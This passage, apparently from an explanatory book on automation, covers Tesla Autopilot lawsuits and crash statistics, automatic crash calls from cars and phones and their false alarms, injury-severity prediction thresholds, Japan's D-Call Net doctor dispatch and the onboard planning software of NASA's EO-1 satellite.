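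Tesla has settled other cases. One concerned Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, who died in California in February 2023 when his Model S hit a stationary fire engine at about 113 km/h. Autopilot had been on for around 12 minutes. His family alleged that Tesla's marketing had led him to trust it too much, and Tesla replied that he had ignored warnings in the car and the manual. In May 2025 a judge allowed the claim to proceed because the name "Autopilot" could reasonably be considered misleading, according to zougla.gr's *Η Tesla πλήρωσε για να κλείσει υπόθεση θανάτου με ενεργοποιημένο το Autopilot*. Tesla settled without admitting liability and so avoided a jury trial over those marketing claims, according to *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026). Tesla also settled a suit over the fatal 2023 crash that led to the visibility investigation,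 according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026).

### Is the assisted car safer?

Tesla says its driver assistance prevents many crashes. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot, compared with about one for every 700,000 miles in the United States overall.

The comparison is unfair because people use assistance mostly where driving is easy. In an invented example, cars crash once per 5 million km on motorways and once per million km in cities, with or without assistance.

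| | With assistance | Without assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 9 million km, 1.8 crashes | 2 million km, 0.4 crashes |
| City | 1 million km, 1 crash | 8 million km, 8 crashes |
| Total | 10 million km, 2.8 crashes | 10 million km, 8.4 crashes |

The assisted cars appear three times as safe, but Teslas are newer than the average American car, and drivers tend to switch assistance off when conditions get difficult.

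Crash counts also depend on how an assisted crash is defined. Tesla counts a crash if Autopilot was active within five seconds of the impact, whereas NHTSA's July letter uses 15 seconds for FSD. A crash eight seconds after the driver took over would count under NHTSA's definition but not Tesla's. Every figure for a Level 2 system also reflects the software and its driver together, including the crashes that the driver prevented, so it is weak evidence of how the software would perform alone.

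Tesla's claim that version 15 handles safety-critical cases "25x better" is even harder to assess. In the release notes, Tesla refers to the rate of critical interventions but doesn't define it or give the underlying numbers. The rate also depends on the driver, since less attentive drivers intervene less.

NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, including FSD, Navigate on Autopilot and manual driving. These figures would give better totals for calculating crash rates, though NHTSA didn't request a breakdown by type of road. Tesla could run a stronger test, modeled on Google's rerouting experiment, by making assistance available to randomly chosen cars in some weeks and not in others. It would then count all their crashes in both sets of weeks, whether or not the system was on. Paying customers might object to losing the feature for a week, but Tesla has 1.7 million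 of them by its own count, so the test would not need many weeks.

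## Cars and phones that call for help

Tesla expects the driver to step in when its software makes a mistake, but automatic crash notification is meant for people who may be unconscious, trapped or too confused to use a phone. Its designers therefore had to decide what the equipment should do when nobody answers. General Motors, the European Union and Apple all chose to treat silence as a possible emergency, but they differ in who handles the call before an ambulance is sent.

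### Three ways to place the call

GM's OnStar at first relied on the airbag to trigger a call. In 2004 it introduced Automatic Crash Response on the Chevrolet Malibu, which uses several sensors to detect a moderate or severe impact from the front, rear or side. The car sends an OnStar adviser the severity and direction of the crash, whether the airbags inflated and whether there was more than one impact, according to Urgent Communications' *OnStar system alerts first responders about serious injuries*. OnStar uses these data to estimate how likely a severe injury is. GM's *How OnStar predicts injuries before paramedics arrive* (2025) reports that advisers arranged help for nearly 40,000 calls in 2024, but this includes all kinds of medical, police and fire emergencies.

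The EU has required its system, eCall, in new types of cars and vans since 31 March 2018. When the car's sensors detect a serious crash, the car dials the European emergency number, 112, and opens a voice line directly to a public operator, without going through a company adviser. The car also sends the **minimum set of data**, a short record in a fixed format that includes its location, its direction of travel and the time of the crash. Under rules the European Commission updated in 2025, the car must also be able to supply two recent earlier locations, which can help show which side of a motorway it was on. Occupants and witnesses can also start a call with a red SOS button, as Flash's *Παγίδα για 16 εκατομμύρια οδηγούς* explains.

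Apple introduced Crash Detection in 2022 on the iPhone 14 and new Apple Watches. A phone has no connection to the car's airbag sensors, so its software has to infer that the owner is in a vehicle and that the vehicle has crashed. Jalopnik's *8 Things Your iPhone Does As You Flip Your Car* lists a Bluetooth connection to a car, road noise and Wi-Fi networks that quickly come and go as signs that the phone is in a moving vehicle. The signs of a crash are a violent jolt, a sudden loss of speed, a change in air pressure and loud sounds picked up by the microphone. Google's Pixel phones had offered crash detection since 2019, but Apple turned its version on by default for far more people.

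According to Apple's current support article, the device displays an alert for 10 seconds after detecting a crash. If the owner does nothing, it makes loud noises and vibrates for another 30 seconds, then calls the emergency services. An earlier version of the article gave 10 seconds instead of 30. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for the current software still gives a total of 20 seconds, so an owner who reads both can't tell how long they have to cancel.

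| | OnStar | eCall | Apple Crash Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Crash sensors in the car | Crash sensors in the car | Motion, sound, air pressure and location |
| Who answers | A company adviser | A 112 operator | A public emergency operator |
| How to stop a false alarm | Tell the adviser | Tell the operator | Dismiss the alert, or tell the operator once the call has started |
| If nobody responds | The adviser contacts the emergency services | The operator has the location and can send help | A recorded message gives the location, and the operator can send help |

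Apple's call is at level 6 on the ten-level scale of automation because the owner has a limited time to veto it. OnStar and eCall are closer to level 7, since the car places the call first and the occupants can explain afterwards.

The designs also differ in who handles false alarms. OnStar's advisers can deal with many of them, at GM's expense, before they reach a public dispatcher. Lee, Wu and colleagues (2019) noted in *Advanced Automatic Collision Notification Research Report* that most such services in the United States required a paid subscription. Apple doesn't charge for the call, but public dispatch centres have to check whether the alarm is real.

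### Why silence has to count

Requiring a phone's owner to press a button before it called for help would keep a human in the loop and prevent nearly all false calls. But it would fail the people who need the feature most, because an unconscious driver can't press a button.

Golden West reported a crash in Manitoba in which a car hit a snowdrift and lost control, and a second vehicle collided with it. An iPhone called 911, the North American emergency number. The operator got no response on the open line and sent help. Both drivers went to hospital with minor injuries, but the operator could not tell from the silence whether anyone was close to death.

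Silence is weak evidence of a crash, because a phone lying on an empty road is silent too. The argument for acting on it is that ignoring a real call can lead to a death, whereas an unnecessary trip wastes a crew's time and may delay its response to someone else.

A human-on-the-loop design is easier to defend here than in a car that brakes for the wrong speed limit, because the machine only makes a phone call, which brings in another person. The operator can call back, ask questions, send a small crew first or recall one that has already left. (Software that helps operators rank emergency calls raises separate questions and has its own EU rules.) But users can cancel the call only if they are near the device and notice the alarm. A skier with a phone deep in a jacket may not hear it, and someone who has left a phone on the roof of a car may be several kilometres away when it falls off.

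### Minutes saved and lives projected

A field test in Erie County, New York, measured how much time an automatic call saves. Between July 1997 and August 2000, researchers fitted about 700 vehicles with crash notification equipment and about 2,600 others with a timer that recorded when a crash happened, then compared these times with dispatchers' records. The US Department of Transportation's *Automated Collision Notification (ACN) Field Operational Test (FOT) Evaluation Report* gives an average notification time of less than 1 minute with the equipment and about 3 minutes without it.

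The longest delays differed much more than the average delays. With automatic notification, the longest was about 2 minutes, while some crashes without it went unreported for 9, 12, 30 and 46 minutes. This suggests that automatic calls matter most when a crash has no witnesses, for example on a country road at night.

However, only 21 equipped vehicles crashed, and the researchers could measure notification times in only 15 of those crashes. They had too little data to tell whether ambulances arrived sooner. The system also sent 31 false notifications because of badly mounted sensors and power faults. In some real crashes it failed because of poor mobile coverage, a low battery or damage from the impact.

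The figures for lives saved are projections. Lee and colleagues cite a 2015 analysis of American road deaths in which notification took 6 minutes on average and emergency crews arrived after 16. Survival was 2% higher when notification took less than 2 minutes. Based on this difference, calls within 1 to 2 minutes were projected to save between 177 and 244 lives a year. But people probably report crashes faster on busy roads, which also tend to be closer to hospitals, so part of the difference in survival may be due to location.

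Lee and colleagues made a more cautious estimate for NHTSA. They started with an average of 21,934 deaths a year in cars and other light vehicles. They then removed the 28% who died instantly, 3% whose crashes would have been too mild to trigger a call and 55% to account for new vehicles that already had the technology:

21,934 × 0.72 × 0.97 × 0.45 ≈ 6,893

If faster notification saves 2% of these people, it saves 138 lives a year. The lower estimate of 46 lives uses a saving of 1% and excludes up to 2,330 people already counted under another benefit, a better choice of hospital. The two estimates equal 0.6% and 0.2% of the original deaths, and both assume mobile coverage everywhere.

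European and Australian studies include projections of 1% to 10% fewer deaths in Europe. The wide range suggests that the results depend heavily on what each study assumed about existing delays in getting help. None of the projections counts people who survived but recovered better because help came sooner, so they may understate the total benefit. They are still much weaker evidence than a comparison of actual deaths with and without the technology would be.

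### Ski slopes, roller coasters and car roofs

False calls from Apple's devices began almost as soon as the iPhone 14 went on sale. The University of Cincinnati (2022), citing the broadcaster WCPO, reported that an Ohio dispatch centre received 12 calls from iPhones on a Kings Island roller coaster between 18 September and 9 October 2022. Many more false calls followed during the ski season.

The Summit County 911 Center in Colorado received 71 automated crash reports from skiers' devices in one December weekend, and none was a real emergency, according to MacRumors (2022). KUNC's *Colorado ski town emergency dispatch centers fielding dozens of automated 911 calls* (2023) reported that Pitkin County received 15 to 20 such calls a day. The sheriff in Cook County, Minnesota, counted 155 false calls after 1 December that winter, according to Fox Business' *Apple crash detection software triggers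 fake 911 calls*.

By mid-January 2023 the problem in Summit County was worse. Entrepreneur reports that the centre received 185 false calls from Apple devices in about a week, twice its usual number of calls for that period. Trina Dummer, who ran the centre, complained that dealing with a phone feature was making her staff neglect people who needed them.

False crash alerts from remote places can trigger expensive searches. In December 2022 a snowmobiler's iPhone sent an alert from the backcountry of British Columbia, and a rescue team flew 40 minutes by helicopter and found him unharmed. The search cost about C$10,000, according to iPhone in Canada's *iPhone 14 Crash Detection Also Triggering False Emergency Calls in Canada*. Search-and-rescue leaders in Canada asked Apple to consider leaving crash detection off by default. That would reduce false alerts from skiers, but many drivers would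 probably never turn it on.

Apple adjusted the detection software in November 2022, before the weekend of 71 calls. Its next update let users report false alarms, and Apple made further adjustments in February 2023. MacRumors (2023) reported that Apple also sent four employees to watch the Summit County dispatchers at work for a day. The longer countdown should help skiers who notice the alarm late, but it delays the call by 20 seconds in a real crash. Apple told Entrepreneur that updates had reduced the rate of mistaken detections. Checking this would require Apple's records, because a dispatch centre can count the calls it receives but not the devices in use.

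More recent complaints are often about dropped phones. In July 2026 police in Sitka, Alaska, received a crash alert from a phone on an island about 24 km away. Their calls went to voicemail, so state troopers, forest staff and a medic went there by boat. They found the phone on a trail, where its owner had dropped it while riding a four-wheeler. The fire chief thought the owner had no idea it had called anyone, according to KCAW's *Dropped cell phone triggers emergency alert on Kruzof Island* (2026).

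Dropped phones are probably harder for the software to recognise than ski falls, because a phone that slides off a car roof was in traffic a moment earlier and does hit something hard. A longer countdown makes no difference if the owner has driven away and can't cancel the call.

The fire department in Tache, a rural municipality in Manitoba, received four iPhone crash alerts in 2024, eight in 2025, and 12 in 2026 by the time its chief spoke to reporters that year. Only four of the 12 were real, according to HeadTopics' *iPhone crash detection feature causes false alarm surge*. The numbers are small, and part of the rise may be because more people own compatible phones. The department no longer sends its full team, which can mean 45 people, to these alerts. But one alert was for a fiery collision between two lorries, and the crew was already on its way when the first person called 911. The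 chief still advises people to leave the feature on.

### Why rare mistakes can outnumber real crashes

A device can be wrong very rarely and still produce mostly false calls, because on any given day almost nobody who carries one has a serious crash. The following figures are illustrative, not measurements. Suppose 100 million devices are in use, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false trigger on any day, and together they detect 200 real crashes a day. The number of false calls is

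100,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 1,000 a day

and the share of calls that are real is

200 / (200 + 1,000) = 1/6

An owner would wait an average of 274 years for a false call and would reasonably consider the phone very reliable, but five out of six calls reaching a dispatcher would be false. A volunteer fire department in Colorado happens to report a similar ratio, about five false alarms for every real emergency, though its figure includes calls from cars as well as phones (Salaz, *Rist Canyon Volunteer Fire Department Warns of False Automated 911 Alerts*). In one case, volunteers searched the roads at night for a truck whose owner was safe at home.

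Engineers can reduce false calls by making the software require stronger evidence before calling, but then it misses some real crashes. The table adds two stricter thresholds to the example, again with invented figures.

| Threshold | False calls a day | Real crashes detected a day | Share of calls that are real | Real crashes lost a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 200 | 17% | 0 |
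| Stricter | 200 | 180 | 47% | 20 |
| Strictest | 50 | 140 | 74% | 60 |

The first change avoids 40 false calls for each real crash it misses. The second avoids fewer than four, so it is a much worse trade-off, even though dispatchers would trust the calls more.

Other people often report the crashes that phones miss. If one in ten missed crashes had no prompt report from anyone else, the first change would leave two crashes a day without a quick call and spare dispatchers 800 false calls. Whether that is worth it depends on how badly hurt the people in those crashes are and what dispatchers would do with the time saved. Apple makes this choice when it sets the threshold, but the consequences fall on injured drivers and public dispatch centres.

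Local rates can also differ greatly from the average. On Summit County's slopes, none of the calls that December weekend were real. A single stricter threshold would reduce those false calls but miss some real crashes on ordinary roads. Better evidence, such as whether the phone was connected to a car just before the impact, can reduce both false calls and missed crashes. Even then, the software shouldn't ignore all alerts from ski resorts, because people also crash on the roads and in the car parks around them.

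### Moving eCall to newer networks

A car can call for help only if it can reach a mobile network. The original eCall uses 2G and 3G networks, which operators are shutting down to make room for newer ones. The replacement, often called next-generation eCall, uses 4G and 5G.

Since 1 January 2026, new types of car and van in the EU have had to support the new version, and 112 centres have had to be able to receive its calls, according to 3G4G (2026). From 1 January 2027 the requirement extends to all newly registered cars. ADSLZone's *Si vas a estrenar coche en 2027* (2026) still gave that date in December 2026 and advised buyers to check when the dealer would register their car. Newer technical standards also become compulsory for new approvals on 1 January 2027. According to IGARR's *EU* (2025), the updated rules introduce tests of back-up power so that a car can still call if a crash cuts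 its main supply.

Older cars do not get the new connection when the law changes. A study for the European Commission estimated that 64 million vehicles could lose eCall when the old networks close, according to Melablog's *L'UE aziona il freno d'emergenza*. The Commission has asked operators to keep at least one of the older networks running until 2030 or later. Operators' plans differ even within one country, such as Spain, where Movistar intends to finish its shutdown in 2027 and Orange aims to keep its old networks until 2030.

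Germany's three main operators already support the new emergency calls over 4G and 5G. Deutsche Telekom plans to close its 2G network in June 2028, and Vodafone will close its in stages from September 2028 to the end of 2030. etn.se's *Nu kan bilar i Tyskland larma via 4G och 5G* reports that it is hard to find reliable information about which version of the system recently sold cars have. Coverage also depends on where the car is, so a system that works at home may fail abroad.

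In the UK, manufacturers have fitted next-generation eCall to all mass-produced cars and light vans registered since September 2025, but the infrastructure isn't ready. The Department for Transport has warned drivers not to rely on it before 31 March 2027, according to Business Motoring's *Next-Generation eCall “should not be relied upon” until March, warns DfT*. British operators will not close their 2G networks until 2029 and 2030, so for now an older car with the original eCall may be more likely to get through.

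## Predicting injuries from crash data

An automatic call can give a dispatcher the location of a crash without showing how badly anyone is hurt. The severity of the injuries affects which hospital is suitable and how many ambulances are needed. In 2007 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) convened a panel of experts to work out how data from the car could help. The CDC's *Recommendations from the Expert Panel* (2008) cites a study in which severely injured patients were 25% less likely to die at a top-level trauma centre, a hospital specially equipped for such injuries, than at a hospital that was not a trauma centre. Ambulances can't take everyone there, because patients with minor injuries would occupy staff and equipment that others need.

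**Advanced automatic crash notification** (AACN), which OnStar has used since 2004, sends crash measurements as well as the location. Software can use these measurements to estimate the probability that someone in the car is seriously injured, which is called **injury severity prediction** (ISP). The software thus does part of the analysis that used to begin when an ambulance crew reached the scene.

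### From crash reports to risk estimates

American researchers proposed URGENCY, an early program for predicting injuries, in 1997, and more than ten versions followed. Since 2007, BMW has offered crash notification in Germany that uses an URGENCY program trained on American crashes. *Injury Estimation for Advanced Automatic Collision* notes that it is unclear whether findings from the United States or Japan apply directly to Germany.

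Hunt, a policy manager at OnStar, writes in *Injury Severity Prediction* (2010) that the company and the GM Foundation helped pay for the CDC panel. Its members included an OnStar vice-president, trauma surgeons, emergency doctors and representatives of 911 centres.

The panel defined a severe injury as an **Injury Severity Score** (ISS) of 15 or more. To calculate the score, doctors grade each injury from 1 (minor) to 6 (normally fatal), take the worst injury in each of the three worst-hurt regions of the body, and add the squares of those grades. For example, a grade 4 kidney injury, a grade 3 thigh fracture and a grade 1 bruise on the face give a score of 16 + 9 + 1 = 26. Some researchers set the threshold at 16, but this makes no difference because no three squares add up to 15.

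Under the panel's protocol, the car sends its change in speed during the crash, the direction of the impact, the type of vehicle, whether there were several impacts and whether the occupants wore seat belts. If the estimated risk of severe injury is at least 20%, an adviser calls the car and asks about the occupants' ages and injuries. A clear answer from an uninjured 30-year-old lowers the estimate. If nobody answers, the estimate stays at 20% or more, and the adviser tells the 911 centre. The adviser can also tell the centre about a worrying answer when the data alone put the risk below 20%.

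### Calculating the risk for one crash

The OnStar model that Kononen, Flannagan and Wang published in 2011 used logistic regression, a standard method for turning several measurements into a probability. Enriquez and Lee, in *Predicting Severe Injury in Motor Vehicle Crashes*, built a similar model for NHTSA from 13,146 vehicles that had crashed between 1999 and 2015. Its formula is

p = e^z / (1 + e^z)

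where p is the probability that at least one occupant has an ISS of 16 or more. The score z starts at −14.4707, and the crash data change it as follows.

| Input | Change to z |
|---|---|
| Change in speed, v, in miles per hour | + 3.5073 × ln(v) |
| Direction of impact | Rear 0; front + 1.0557; right + 1.7839; left + 2.6775 |
| More than one impact | + 0.5392 |
| Everyone wearing a seat belt | − 1.4283 |
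| Type of vehicle | Car 0; van − 0.4891; pickup − 0.5337; SUV − 0.7507 |

Suppose another vehicle hits a car on the left, the driver's side in the United States, and pushes it into a lamp post. Everyone is wearing a belt, and the car's speed changes by 25 mph (40 km/h). Then

z = −14.4707 + 3.5073 × 3.2189 + 2.6775 + 0.5392 − 1.4283 ≈ −1.393

and p is 19.9%, just under the panel's threshold. Small changes to the crash have large effects.

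| Crash | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| As described | 19.9% |
| Change in speed of 26 mph instead of 25 | 22.2% |
| One impact instead of two | 12.7% |
| Impact from the front instead of the left | 4.7% |
| SUV instead of a car | 10.5% |
| At least one person without a belt | 50.9% |

A difference of 1 mph is enough to cross the threshold, and the uncertainty in the measurements is much larger than that. The model learned from crash investigators' estimates of the change in speed, which can be up to 23% lower than what the car's own recorder shows. At that extreme, 25 mph on the recorder corresponds to about 19 mph in the investigators' data, and the risk in the example falls to 9%.

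Enriquez and Lee's model leaves out age, but OnStar's includes it. *Second Generation AACN Injury Severity Prediction Algorithm*, presented by Wang, Kohoyda-Inglis and colleagues in 2017, describes a version in which having someone aged 55 or over in the car multiplies the odds of a severe injury by about 3.3, raising a 10% risk to 27%. The car can't detect anyone's age, so the adviser has to learn it by talking to the people inside, which won't work if the driver is alone and unconscious.

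### What the 20% threshold implies

Let M be the harm of missing a serious injury and F the harm of an unnecessary urgent transport. For someone with a risk p, doing nothing has an expected harm of p × M, and urgent transport has an expected harm of (1 − p) × F. These are equal when

M / F = (1 − p) / p

At a 20% threshold, the ratio M / F is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. A service that applies this threshold consistently and trusts the estimates treats a missed serious injury as four times as bad as an unnecessary urgent transport. The panel called a 20% risk "significant" but did not set out such a calculation. More crash data could improve the estimate of p, but M / F, and therefore the threshold an engineer sets in the software, depends on how people weigh deaths and disabilities against money and crowded hospitals.

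At this threshold, Enriquez and Lee's model had a **sensitivity** of 26%, meaning it flagged 26% of the vehicles with a severely injured occupant. Its **specificity** was 99%, meaning it left 99% of the other vehicles unflagged. It missed 59% of the vehicles in which someone was fatally injured. The American College of Surgeons recommends missing no more than about 5% of severely injured patients, and accepts sending 25% to 35% of people with minor injuries to major trauma centres to achieve this.

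Enriquez and Lee therefore compared lower thresholds. They started from an upper estimate of 721 lives saved a year if the model identified 90% of fatally injured people. They valued each life saved at $6.7 million and each unnecessary treatment at a trauma centre at $7,500. The numbers of people in the table are calculated from their dollar totals.

| Threshold | Implied M / F | Lives saved a year | Unnecessary trauma centre patients a year | Benefits minus costs |
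|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 337 | 11,600 | $2.2 billion |
| 6% | 16 | 552 | 95,600 | $3.0 billion |
| 0.8% | 124 | 735 | 629,000 | $0.2 billion |

The net benefit is highest at a threshold of about 6%, but Enriquez and Lee recommended 0.8%. They wanted to save as many lives as possible without total costs exceeding total benefits, and 0.8% also comes close to the surgeons' targets. Compared with 6%, it saves about 183 more lives at an extra cost of $4 billion, or $22 million per life, which is more than three times the value they assign to a life. That choice can be reasonable, but the cost figures alone don't justify it. The $7,500 figure also appears to leave out any harm to other patients if half a million more people a year arrive at trauma centres.

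### A field test with 11 serious injuries

Wang and colleagues tested OnStar's injury predictions against medical records for 924 people in 836 Michigan crashes from 2008 to 2011. Only 11 of these people had severe injuries. The first version of the algorithm, whose results were published in 2015, used four directions of impact. The second version used the exact angle and added the effect of having a passenger on the right.

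| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Severely injured people flagged | 7 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| Sensitivity | 64% | 73% |
| Other people wrongly flagged | 55 of 913 | 61 of 913 |
| Specificity | 94% | 93% |

The second version identified one more severely injured person than the first and raised six more false alarms, though Wang and colleagues describe the improvement in sensitivity as significant. The test was also not independent, because the injuries of right-side passengers in the first field test had given the researchers the idea for part of the change, and they then checked the new version on the same 924 people. They fitted the new model to a separate national set of crashes, where the improvement was small. Given one vehicle with a severely injured occupant and one without, the first version ranked them correctly 86.5% of the time and the second 87.2%.

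Of the 69 people the second version flagged, 8 were severely injured, or about 12%. With accurate estimates, the share should probably have been above 20%, the minimum risk for a flag. The gap may arise partly because the software estimates the risk for a whole vehicle and then flags everyone in it. Wang and colleagues also suggest that OnStar's newer cars protected people better than the cars in the national data. A model trained on old crashes can therefore become less accurate as cars improve. *Injury Severity Prediction Algorithm Based on Select Vehicle Category for Advanced Automatic* (Ejima, Goto and colleagues, 2022) describes a version developed for vehicles like Subaru's. That version ranked pairs of vehicles correctly 85% of the time in data from 1999 to 2015, but 82% in crashes from 2017 to 2019.

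Missing records add to the uncertainty. The researchers had to exclude 184 other people from the first field test, including 71 whose medical records they couldn't get and 77 without a police report. They found no sign that these people's crashes or injuries were unusual. But if just three of them had severe injuries, the second version's sensitivity could have been anywhere from 57% to 79%. The researchers also assumed that anyone who didn't go to hospital had no severe injury, which is probably true in nearly every case.

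When the researchers removed age and sex from the first version, its sensitivity fell from 64% to 45%, equivalent to finding five of 11 cases instead of seven. The test with age and sex therefore shows what the software can do after someone in the car has given those details, or with records collected later. The software may do worse when nobody in the car can speak.

Even when the adviser learns an occupant's age, the model makes the same adjustment for someone of 56 as for someone of 90, although the risk rises faster with advancing age. Wang and colleagues found that a cutoff of 55 worked better than one of 60, and concluded that finer age information would not help. But comparing two cutoffs doesn't show whether a model in which risk keeps rising with age would work better.

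A later paper, *Crash Telemetry-Based Injury Severity Prediction is Equivalent to or Out-Performs Field Protocols* (2019), compared the software with the 2006 national field triage scheme, the rules ambulance crews used to sort patients by how urgently they needed care. It reports a sensitivity of 56% to 66% and a specificity of 75% to 88% for the scheme. The software's figures were again 73% and 93%, from the same 924 people. With only 11 severe injuries, the 95% confidence interval for the software's sensitivity runs from 41% to 91%. This includes the scheme's whole range, so the data do not establish that the software finds more severe injuries.

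The evidence for fewer false alarms is stronger. The interval for specificity is only 92% to 95%, and at the crews' best specificity, 88%, there would have been about 110 false alarms instead of 61. But the crews' figures came from earlier studies of other patients. If those patients were more often visibly hurt than the people in OnStar's crashes, the crews had a harder task.

The two methods could also be used together, though the comparison presents them as alternatives. A dispatcher could use the prediction first, and the crew could correct it after examining the patient.

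### What American dispatchers and crews do with it

In practice, an OnStar prediction works as advice, whatever its legal status. The CDC panel wanted the OnStar adviser to tell the 911 centre about the risk, and the centre to respond according to local rules. A dispatcher who ignores the prediction sends the usual response.

In 2010, OnStar's advisers read the crash data aloud to 911 centres because the centres had no way to show them on their existing screens, Hunt wrote. Stewart Wang, who led the field tests, said in HMP Global Learning Network's *Advanced Automatic Crash Notification* that ambulance services had rarely received such data and had been right to doubt unproven predictions. He said that after the first field test, crews should consider a high-risk report at least as accurate as their best colleague's assessment. This is a bold claim, since the test included only 11 severe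 injuries and the software found seven of them.

The national triage guidelines have included vehicle data since 2006. Crews first check a patient's vital signs and visible injuries, then look at how the crash happened. Speed had been of limited use for judging the crash because crews had trouble estimating it from a wreck, but a car's sensors can measure the change in speed directly. The current guidelines, from 2021, still list vehicle data consistent with severe injury as a sign of a high-risk crash. This is a moderate-risk criterion, ranked below signs such as dangerously low blood pressure. Patients who meet only a moderate-risk criterion should preferably go to a trauma centre, but not necessarily one of the highest level. Crews can therefore use a prediction of severe injury as a reason to choose a trauma centre even when the patient looks well.

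### Japan's doctor helicopters

In Japan, an injury prediction from a system called D-Call Net can prompt a hospital to send a doctor by helicopter. Toyota, Honda and a helicopter medical network began piloting the system in November 2015, and the two carmakers paid for part of its development. *A System That Uses Advanced Automatic Collision Notification Technology to Dispatch Doctors* (Motomura, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works.

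| Step | Who or what does it |
|---|---|
| Send the crash data to a call centre | The car, automatically |
| Estimate the risk of death or severe injury for the driver and front passenger | A server, automatically |
| Try to speak to the driver | An operator |
| Pass the details to the fire department, if the driver accepts help or does not answer | The call centre |
| E-mail the details to doctors at the nearest helicopter base | The server, automatically |
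| Decide whether to launch | Doctors and the fire department |

The helicopter is supposed to launch when the predicted risk is 5% or more. The designers chose this threshold to miss fewer than 10% of severe injuries, and accepted that about 60% of people with minor injuries would also have a predicted risk that high. By the formula given earlier, choosing 5% means counting a missed injury as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary launch. This threshold is only roughly comparable with the American 20%, because the Japanese model defines a severe injury as one that needs at least 30 days of hospital treatment.

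Most of the expected time saving comes from not waiting for an ambulance crew to examine the patient and ask for a doctor. In Chiba, near Tokyo, helicopter requests came an average of 20 minutes after a serious crash. In field training with D-Call Net, they came in less than 3 minutes. Motomura and colleagues cite a projection that the system could have saved 282 of the 4,863 people who died on Japan's roads in 2010, if every vehicle had carried it and it had also covered pedestrians and cyclists. In October 2019, fewer than 2% of vehicles had it.

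By then the system had sent 665 notifications, and the risk had reached 5% in 215 of the crashes. Helicopters launched for only four of these. In 99 of the other 211, the driver refused help, and in 64 the base did not send a helicopter because of darkness, bad weather, another call or local rules.

The first launch, in April 2017, was for a driver whose predicted risk was only 1%. The driver had bruises, and the ambulance crew cancelled the flight. In January 2018 a doctor reached a crash in Chiba 29 minutes sooner than usual. The driver of the equipped car had a predicted risk of 19% and only bruises, but the other driver needed hospital treatment for fractures. In December 2018, after an equipped car and a truck collided in a snowstorm on Hokkaido, a doctor arrived 20 minutes sooner than usual. The car's driver and passenger each had a predicted risk of 67%. Both went into intensive care,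 and the truck driver died.

In the fourth case, in Gifu in March 2019, the predictions were 15% and 6%, and the fire department initially decided not to send a helicopter. The two people in the equipped car had minor injuries, but a teenager in the other vehicle had a kidney injury and an open thigh fracture, with an ISS of 26. The helicopter took off 55 minutes after the crash. In all three crashes that a doctor attended, the most badly hurt person was in the vehicle without a prediction, so a low score for an equipped car is a poor reason to assume that nobody needs a doctor.

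D-Call Net had led to eight doctor dispatches by November 2020, according to *Activated Actual Cases of Doctor Dispatch System by D-Call Net* (Motomura, 2021). *In-Depth Accident Study on D-Call Net Vehicles by Medical Engineering Collaboration*, by Kiuchi, Shinohara and Ishikawa, reports more than 20 after about six years of operation. The study investigated 21 crashes from 2021 and obtained injury information for 20 people in the front seats, all with a predicted risk of at least 8%. Three of the 20 had severe injuries. These numbers can't measure how many severe injuries the system misses, because carmakers tended to report crashes with high predictions and none of the 21 fell below the threshold.

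One driver with a predicted risk of 100% was unhurt. The car had hit an impact absorber at a motorway junction at 128 km/h. Its recorder showed a speed change of 132 km/h, including a slight rebound, in a quarter of a second, an average deceleration of about 15 times gravity. The same change in a tenth of a second would have averaged about 37 times gravity. The model used the size of the change but not its duration, so it could not distinguish this cushioned stop from a much more violent one.

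In another of the crashes, a lorry pushed a car into the path of an oncoming lorry at night, when the helicopter could not fly. The prediction was 94%, and the hospital sent a doctor by road before the ambulance reached the scene, which saved 22 minutes. The two people with known severe injuries were in the back seats, which the prediction does not cover.

Kiuchi and colleagues report that very few trauma centres launch a helicopter on the alert alone, and they advise careful thought before more do. *Effectiveness of a Doctor Dispatch System Activated by an Advanced Automatic Collision*, by Otaguro, Motomura and colleagues, describes a 79-year-old woman who drove into a cliff. The fire department received the alert after 1 minute and requested the helicopter after 9, and the doctors reached her after 28. An automatic launch could have saved up to eight minutes, but the same rule would also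 send helicopters to many people with only bruises. A base already responding to one crash may then have to turn down the next.

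## Satellites that choose what to photograph

D-Call Net calculates a risk automatically, but doctors and the fire department decide whether to launch a helicopter. Controllers of the first Landsat decided when to switch on its scanner, and people on the ground examined whatever it recorded. Since 2004, a few satellites have carried software that examines pictures in orbit and uses the results to choose which ones to keep or what to photograph next, without human approval.

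### Earth Observing-1 plans its own pictures

NASA launched Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) in November 2000 to test new cameras. *Enhancing Science and Automating Operations using Onboard Autonomy* (Sherwood, Chien and colleagues, 2006) describes how people ran it at first. Scientists and engineers met every week to choose targets, and a mission planner turned their choices into commands by hand. Ground stations often shipped the data on tape, which took several days. A scientist who spotted a forest fire in a picture had to ask for another picture at the next weekly meeting.

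From 2003, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) and their partners uploaded the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, a set of programs that could do this work on board. *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005) gives an example in which the satellite photographs Mount Etna and a science program searches the picture for fresh lava. If the program finds some, it submits a request for another picture, and a planning program called CASPER fits the request into the schedule. If the science program finds no activity, the satellite does not send the picture down.

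CASPER works by repairing a faulty plan. If two observations together need more power than the satellite has, the program detects the conflict, moves or deletes one of the observations and checks the plan again, until no conflict remains. A third program, SCL, turns the plan into detailed commands and checks each one before passing it to the satellite's original control software.

The mission had cost over $100 million, so the engineers repeated the important safety checks at several levels. To keep an instrument from overheating, for example, operators checked that every command to switch it on had a matching command to switch it off. CASPER scheduled the two together, SCL switched the instrument off if it stayed on too long, and the original software could shut it down independently. The new programs also ran on the data recorder's processor, which was separate from the main processor.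 These checks protected the satellite but couldn't show whether the science program had judged a picture correctly.

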